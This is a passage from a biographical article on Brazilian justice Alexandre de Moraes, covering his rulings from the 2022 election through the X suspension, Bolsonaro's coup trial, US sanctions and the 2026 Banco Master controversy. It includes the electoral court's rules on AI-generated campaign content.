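On the day of the run-off, 30 October 2022, the Federal Highway Police, who answered to Bolsonaro's government, stopped vehicles at hundreds of roadblocks. Many were in the Northeast, where Lula was strongest. The night before, Moraes had banned operations against voters' transport. Acting alone as TSE president, he summoned the force's director, Silvinei Vasques, and threatened him with arrest if the stops continued. He rejected calls to extend voting hours, saying the police had delayed voters but nobody had lost the chance to vote.

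Lula won with 60.3 million votes, just under 51% of the valid total. On 22 November Bolsonaro's Liberal Party (PL) asked the TSE to discard the run-off votes from about 280,000 older machines, citing what it called a flaw in their records. Brazilians had used the same machines in the first round, when the PL won more seats in the Chamber of Deputies than any other party. Moraes gave the party 24 hours to include the first round in its complaint. It declined, and on 23 November he dismissed the case and fined the PL's coalition R$22.9 million for litigating in bad faith. He later lifted the fine on the PL's two allies, which said they had not supported the challenge, and the full TSE upheld the fine on the PL in December.

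The sum was very large, and critics feared it would deter parties from making legitimate complaints. But Moraes's demand showed within a day that a party that believed the machines were faulty would also have had to doubt the seats it had won.

When Moraes certified Lula's victory in December, he warned that he already knew which groups were behind the attacks on the election and that they would be held fully accountable, according to Congresso em Foco. Critics could reasonably object to this public promise because he was also the STF rapporteur of the inquiries into such groups.

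### After 8 January

On 8 January 2023 Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court building. Within hours Moraes, acting as STF rapporteur, suspended the governor of the Federal District, Ibaneis Rocha, for 90 days and ordered the authorities to clear the protest camps outside army barracks. He then ordered the arrest of Anderson Torres, who had been the district's security secretary and before that Bolsonaro's justice minister, and of Fábio Augusto Vieira, the former commander of the district's Military Police.

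The full STF upheld the suspension and the arrests that week by nine votes to two, with Mendonça and Kassio Nunes Marques, Bolsonaro's two appointees, dissenting. Moraes let Rocha return to office in March. Removing an elected governor, even for a few days, is a drastic step for one judge to take alone. His defenders could point to the speed of the emergency and his colleagues' quick review. But the old objection had also grown stronger, because the rioters had wrecked the court's own building.

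### Bolsonaro's ineligibility

The electoral court (TSE) banned Bolsonaro from elections over his conduct before the 2022 vote. On 18 July 2022 he called foreign ambassadors to his official residence and told them, in a meeting broadcast on state television, that Brazil's voting system was unsafe. The Democratic Labour Party (PDT) sued in the TSE. On 30 June 2023 the court ruled by five votes to two that he had abused political power and misused official media, and barred him from standing for office for eight years from the 2022 election.

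The rapporteur was Benedito Gonçalves, a judge from the STJ. The dissenters, Raul Araújo and Nunes Marques, didn't think the meeting was serious enough to justify the penalty. Moraes voted with the majority, but as president he voted last, after four judges had decided the outcome. He said the court was answering a flood of lies about the electoral system, and that Bolsonaro had used public resources to spread them.

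Moraes presided over the court, but it did not need his vote to reach the ruling. Counting the ruling among his acts against Bolsonaro, as is often done, therefore gives him too much of the credit or blame. Bolsonaro's later criminal trial was a separate matter for the STF.

### Requests between the two courts

Moraes held both posts at once. In August 2024 the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo published messages from August 2022 to May 2023 showing how his staff at the two courts had worked together. According to Folha, Airton Vieira, an assistant judge in his STF office, used WhatsApp to ask Eduardo Tagliaferro, the head of the TSE's disinformation unit, for reports on particular people, many of them Bolsonaro supporters. Moraes then used such reports in Inquiry 4781, including to block accounts. Folha reported that some of the paperwork made it look as if the TSE had sent the material unprompted.

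Moraes replied that the requests were official and proper, that the reports were recorded in the inquiry files, and that the prosecutor-general's office had followed the proceedings. He said that the TSE had the power to gather such information and that it would have been "schizophrenic" for him to write formally to himself. Barroso, by then the STF's president, and other justices defended him in open court.

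Moraes has a point about the letter, since one office may properly pass evidence to another and he headed both. But the form of the request still matters to a defendant. If a judge's staff choose a target and ask for a report, but the file suggests that another court first reported the concern, the defence is misled about how the case began. Moraes addressed his authority to ask for the reports, but said much less about why the paperwork concealed, if Folha was right, who had asked for them.

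### The 2024 rules on artificial intelligence

Moraes's last large task at the TSE was preparing for the municipal elections of October 2024. In December 2023 he signed an agreement with the national telecommunications agency that gave the court a direct line to it. On 27 February 2024 the court approved twelve resolutions, which it had revised after public hearings in January, according to IDP's *Construindo Consensos* (2024).

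Cármen Lúcia, the court's vice-president, wrote the rules on AI as rapporteur of the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024). Moraes presided over the session and became the rules' most vocal advocate. He warned that candidates who used AI against opponents could lose their candidacy or their seat, according to JURIST's *Brazil electoral authority warns against employing artificial intelligence in electoral campaigning* (2024).

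Campaigns may use AI-made images and sound if they say so clearly and name the technology. The notice goes at the start of a recording, as a watermark on a still image, and on every page of printed material. Routine touch-ups, logos and ordinary photo montages need no label. A campaign may also use a chatbot, but not to impersonate the candidate or any other real person.

The resolution bans deepfakes, meaning synthetic audio or video that creates or alters the image or voice of a person, living, dead or fictional, in order to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies even if the deepfake is labeled or the person agrees, so a candidate can't clone their own voice for a campaign message. Candidates who violate the ban can lose their registration or, if elected, their mandate.

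Platforms must act against false claims that could damage the election, refuse to sell promotion for them, and assess in each election year the risks their services create. They must act when they detect a false claim or a user reports it, without waiting for a judge. During the election period they share liability if they don't immediately remove certain material, including unlabelled AI content, hate speech and threats against electoral staff. The liability rule was the most contested part. The 2014 internet law generally made platforms liable for users' posts only after they ignored a court order, and critics said the TSE was rewriting a statute.

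The resolution also handled repeated posts differently from Moraes's 2022 text. Local electoral judges now had to follow the full TSE's decisions on identical or substantially similar content, and the court had to publish those decisions, including refusals to remove content, in a searchable register. This left less to the TSE president's discretion and let outsiders check how the court decided what to remove. For the 2026 election, the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) kept this framework, banned new AI content showing candidates or public figures from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, and prohibited AI systems from recommending candidates.

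When the court approved the 2024 rules, Moraes told Cármen Lúcia that she would be fighting digital militias strengthened by AI, according to Showmetech. She succeeded him as president on 3 June 2024, four months before the municipal vote. He left the electoral court but kept his seat on the STF and his inquiries there.

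## Supreme Court work and the dispute over his conduct, June 2024 to December 2026

In 2024, the year he left the TSE, Moraes won a full professorship at USP's law school, where he already taught. Full professor is the highest academic rank in Brazil, and candidates must compete for the post and defend a thesis. Moraes's thesis was published in 2025 as *Democracia e redes sociais*. In the foreword, Celso de Mello, a former president of the STF, wrote that the thesis had earned Moraes the title.

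### The thesis on digital populism

The thesis is about "extremist digital populism", Moraes's term for political groups that use social media to manipulate voters and discredit democratic institutions. He was already using the phrase in public speeches, and *Digital populism and extremist digital populism* (2024) examined how it appeared in news headlines on three dates that year. The book reviews the European Union's laws on platforms and Brazil's own stalled bill, then discusses the electoral courts' work in 2022. In one section, Moraes argues that the TSE's October 2022 resolution on disinformation, his own work, was constitutional.

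In a speech in Lisbon on 28 June 2024, Moraes (2024) argued that populists have always exploited economic frustration, but that two things have changed since the 1930s. After the Second World War, countries such as Germany and Italy gave courts the power to strike down laws, so today's populists treat judges as the enemy. Populists also now have social media, which he called an "atomic bomb" of communication. Platforms have data on what each person searches for, he said, so someone who opposes abortion first receives accurate information on the subject and then false claims about the party they already dislike.

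He described artificial intelligence as both a threat and a remedy. In February 2024 he warned new USP students that AI could change his words and lip movements in a recording of that talk, and that millions would see the fake before he could disprove it (Faculdade de Direito da USP's *Temos de ficar alertas e fortalecer a democracia* (2024)). In Lisbon he said platforms had told him that AI let them remove 93% of child sexual abuse material before it got a single like, and that they sent doubtful cases to human reviewers within two hours. He had asked why they couldn't do the same with Nazi, racist and anti-democratic posts. By his account, they said they could if someone set objective criteria, but several would do so only if their competitors did too, because hateful content is profitable.

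The comparison is weaker than he made it sound, because child abuse images are illegal in nearly any context, while whether a post attacks democracy often depends on who wrote it and why. Moraes also told the audience that nobody wanted to define which news was true, and that he was asking for transparent algorithms and a ban on objectively defined content. Yet his own electoral court had split four to three in 2022 over a video in which the rapporteur found nothing untrue.

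### The suspension of X

Moraes's dispute with Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, began in April 2024. Musk accused him of betraying the constitution by ordering X to block accounts, and Moraes opened a criminal inquiry into Musk for alleged obstruction, among other things. In August X closed its office in Brazil, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its staff there. The closure left X without the legal representative that Brazilian law requires.

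Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a legal representative in Brazil. When it didn't, he suspended the network across the country on 30 August 2024 and set a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who reached it through a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location. He had also frozen the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet company, to secure payment of the fines X owed. The Supreme Court's First Panel, on which Moraes sits, unanimously upheld the suspension on 2 September.

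X briefly became available again that month after it moved traffic to servers run by Cloudflare, an internet services company. X called this an unintended side effect, while the telecommunications agency saw a deliberate attempt to evade the order. On 20 September X agreed to appoint a representative. It then paid its fines, and Moraes let it return on 8 October.

José Geraldo de Sousa Júnior, a law professor and former rector of the University of Brasília, called the suspension correct and essential to national sovereignty in Correio Braziliense's *Moraes tem o poder que a Constituição lhe atribui* (2024). The case against the company was strong, since X could have appealed against the blocking orders instead of ignoring them. The VPN fine is much harder to defend, because ordinary users had not disobeyed anyone. Luiz Fux, a member of the panel, objected to penalising people who had no part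 in the case. The freeze on Starlink also held one company liable for another's debts, although the two had different shareholders.

### Who answers for users' posts

In Lisbon, Moraes had compared a platform to the owner of a warehouse where a tenant makes cocaine. He said the owner is not responsible if he doesn't know, but is if he finds out and asks for 10% more rent. He could help make this view law in June 2025, when the STF ruled on Article 19 of the 2014 internet law, which made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order to remove them.

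Moraes joined the eight-to-three majority that found the article partly unconstitutional. Under the new rule, a platform can be liable if it leaves illegal content up after a user complains, although defamation claims still require a court order. Courts presume it responsible for illegal material in paid advertisements and in posts distributed by bots. It must also act against the gravest content, such as terrorism, child sexual abuse and anti-democratic crimes, without waiting for a complaint. It is liable for such content if its systems fail as a whole, not for each post it misses.

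The warehouse comparison fits advertising well, because the platform takes money for the specific item. It fits complaints less well, because a complaint doesn't prove that a post is illegal, and a company that risks damages for keeping a post up but nothing for deleting it will tend to delete it. The three dissenters, André Mendonça, Edson Fachin and Kassio Nunes Marques, would have kept the court-order rule, which helps protect lawful posts from deletion but leaves harmful ones online for longer.

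### Bolsonaro's trial

On 11 September 2025 the First Panel convicted Jair Bolsonaro of plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. Moraes was the rapporteur and voted first. Prosecutors relied on a draft decree to overturn the result, testimony from former military commanders that Bolsonaro had discussed such measures with them, and a written plan to kill Lula, his running mate Geraldo Alckmin and Moraes. Bolsonaro denied planning a coup and said he had only considered options within the constitution.

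Four justices voted to convict Bolsonaro. Fux voted to acquit him and argued that the STF had no jurisdiction over a president who had left office.

The defence objected mainly that Moraes was judging people who had allegedly planned to murder him. He had also supervised the investigation and the plea deal of Mauro Cid, Bolsonaro's former aide and a central witness. In December 2024 the full STF voted nine to one against removing him from the case. Barroso, then the court's president, reasoned that a coup attempt harms the whole public, so Moraes was not its victim in the legal sense.

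That position has a good practical basis, because if a threat disqualified a judge, defendants could get rid of any judge they feared. But it doesn't explain why Moraes had to be the rapporteur, when a colleague who wasn't a target of the assassination plan could have led the same case. His vote didn't decide the verdict, since three of the five votes were enough. His influence over the evidence is harder to measure, because a rapporteur rules on what the police may search and which witnesses the court hears.

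### The American sanctions

The trial also brought Moraes into conflict with the United States. On 18 July 2025 the State Department barred him and other STF justices from entering the country, alleging "political persecution" of Bolsonaro and violations of the rights of Americans as well as Brazilians. On 30 July the Treasury imposed sanctions on him under the Magnitsky Act, which allows it to freeze the US assets of foreigners it accuses of serious human rights abuses or corruption. The Treasury accused Moraes of arbitrary detentions and of suppressing free speech. In September it extended the sanctions to his wife.

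Moraes had no assets in the United States. He said he would ignore the sanctions and stay on as rapporteur. President Lula condemned the sanctions as interference in Brazil's courts. José Augusto Fontoura Costa, a law professor at USP, said on a radio programme that Moraes had not violated human rights (Costa, 2025, *Alexandre de Moraes não violou direitos humanos*).

Part of the American complaint had some basis, because Moraes had ordered US companies, often under seal, to block the accounts of people living in the United States. The claim about Bolsonaro was weaker, because he had lawyers and a public trial, and one of his judges voted to acquit him.

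The United States lifted its sanctions on Moraes and his wife on 12 December 2025, although it had not withdrawn its accusations and Moraes had not changed his approach. Two days earlier, Brazil's lower house had passed a bill to shorten the sentences of Bolsonaro and others convicted over the coup attempt, and US officials welcomed the bill. The timing suggests that the sanctions had more to do with Bolsonaro's fate than with Moraes's conduct as a judge.

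### Banco Master

Moraes became vice-president of the STF in September 2025, with Fachin as president. By tradition he is next in line for the presidency, and the justices are due to vote on it in 2027. But by September 2026 a scandal over a failed bank had put his succession in doubt, as Terra's *Respeito às tradições normativas x custo reputacional da escolha* (2026) reported.

Brazil's Central Bank closed Banco Master, which belonged to Daniel Vorcaro, in November 2025 during a fraud investigation. The next month the newspaper O Globo reported that the law firm of Moraes's wife had a contract with Master worth up to R$129 million over three years. It also reported that Moraes had spoken to the Central Bank's president on Master's behalf. Moraes denied this, saying his meetings with the president had dealt only with the effects of the American sanctions. He also said his wife's firm had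 never acted before the Central Bank in the proposed sale of Master to another bank.

On 1 September 2026 a Federal Police report on the case became public. Messages and other records in it pointed to a close relationship between Moraes and Vorcaro. They included messages about the investigations into the bank and material on the bank's dealings with the law firm. The police recovered no replies from Moraes. The report did not name him as the subject of a formal investigation, and prosecutors have not charged him with a crime.

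Three of Brazil's largest newspapers, *O Estado de S. Paulo*, *O Globo* and *Folha de S.Paulo*, published editorials within two days calling for Moraes to leave the court. By 3 September the Senate, which can remove a justice, had received 55 new petitions for his impeachment.

Without the replies, the messages are better evidence of what Vorcaro wanted than of what Moraes did. The contract raises a problem regardless of the messages. At his 2017 Senate hearing, Moraes promised to withdraw from any case in which his wife's firm acted. Withdrawing stops a justice from ruling for a relative's client, but it doesn't stop a client from hiring the relative in the hope of gaining access to the justice. Even if Moraes's denials are entirely true, a contract of that size would still give people reason to wonder what the bank expected in return.

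### Was the police report valid?

Before the STF could decide whether to investigate Moraes, it had to deal with an objection from Paulo Gonet, the prosecutor-general, to the police report that Mendonça, the rapporteur of the Master case, had requested. Gonet argued that the report was invalid because a justice can't request one about a colleague without first asking the full court. Mendonça replied that he had only asked the police to identify who had received Vorcaro's suspicious messages, and that he sent the matter to the other justices once the police identified Moraes (Martins and Schreiber, 2026, *Por que julgamento do caso Moraes no STF pode ser retomado*).

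If Mendonça had no idea who the recipient was when he made the request, he had no reason to ask the court for permission to investigate a colleague. The request looks more like an investigation of a fellow justice without permission if he already suspected Moraes.

Moraes responded by accusing Mendonça of acting illegally and with political bias in running both the Master inquiry and another into fraud at the INSS, the social security agency. Bolsonaro's allies had long made much the same complaint about Moraes's inquiries. The similarity doesn't make him wrong about Mendonça, but it makes it harder for him to dismiss their concern about how much power a rapporteur has.

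### The session of 15 September

The full court met on 15 September 2026 to consider the police report and a possible investigation of Moraes, but did not reach a vote on either. Justice Gilmar Mendes first proposed that the court judge the matter together with Moraes's accusations against Mendonça, and the justices spent much of the bad-tempered session arguing about his proposal.

Cármen Lúcia voted to keep the cases separate, making the count four to four, and apologised to the Brazilian people, according to Meio News' *Dino pede vista durante voto de Cármen Lúcia; e suspende julgamento* (2026). Flávio Dino then asked for more time to study the case, a request any justice can use to suspend a judgment for up to 90 days. Fachin granted it, left Dino's vote out of the count and announced a result of four to three for separate cases. Dino did not protest. Some justices may have voted with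 the investigation in mind, but the count doesn't show how many would support one.

During the session, Dino had expressed concern about the approaching general election, according to Mendes and Maia (2026), in *STF encerra sessão de caso Moraes sem definição*. Jornal de Brasília's *Dino deve devolver relatório sobre Moraes a julgamento após 2º turno* (2026) reported that his allies expected him to return the case after the presidential run-off in October. Martins and Schreiber put his deadline at 15 December. Correio do Povo's *Entenda como funciona o pedido de vista no STF* explained that the 90 days run from the publication of the session's minutes, so the deadline may fall somewhat later. Fachin must then schedule a new session, and the court is in recess from 20 December to 1 February, so the justices may not resume the case until 2027.

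### His cases at the end of 2026

Moraes kept his seat and most of his powers, but he lost control of the inquiry that had made him famous. Fachin suspended him as rapporteur of the fake news inquiry shortly before the September session. In November Fachin closed an investigation, probably the same one, that VEJA's *Um revés para Alexandre de Moraes em um momento de crise* (2026) called a symbol of Moraes's work.

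According to Borges (2026), in *Como Alexandre de Moraes controla assuntos que podem mudar a cena política*, Moraes remained in charge of two politically important matters: the rules for plea deals and the challenge to the sentencing law. The lower house had passed the bill for that law two days before Washington lifted its sanctions. Lula vetoed the bill in January 2026, but it later became law.

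On 3 December, Moraes refused a request from the left-wing PSOL-Rede federation and kept the judgment of that law online, where justices file written votes instead of debating in open session. He said the online format would not harm the discussion, according to Terra's *Moraes nega pedido da federação PSOL-Rede e mantém o julgamento virtual* (2026). Written votes may be just as thorough, but the public can't watch the justices question one another about a law that affects a former president's time in prison.

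The next day, InfoMoney's *Moraes diz que eventuais decretos de anistia sobre 8 de Janeiro* (2026) reported his view that any decree granting an amnesty for the 8 January attacks, or even a partial pardon for those involved in the coup attempt, would be unconstitutional. In 2023, the STF had annulled a political pardon that Bolsonaro gave to an allied congressman, Daniel Silveira. The sentencing law shortens prison terms without pardoning anyone, so Moraes's comments concerned decrees that no president had yet issued.
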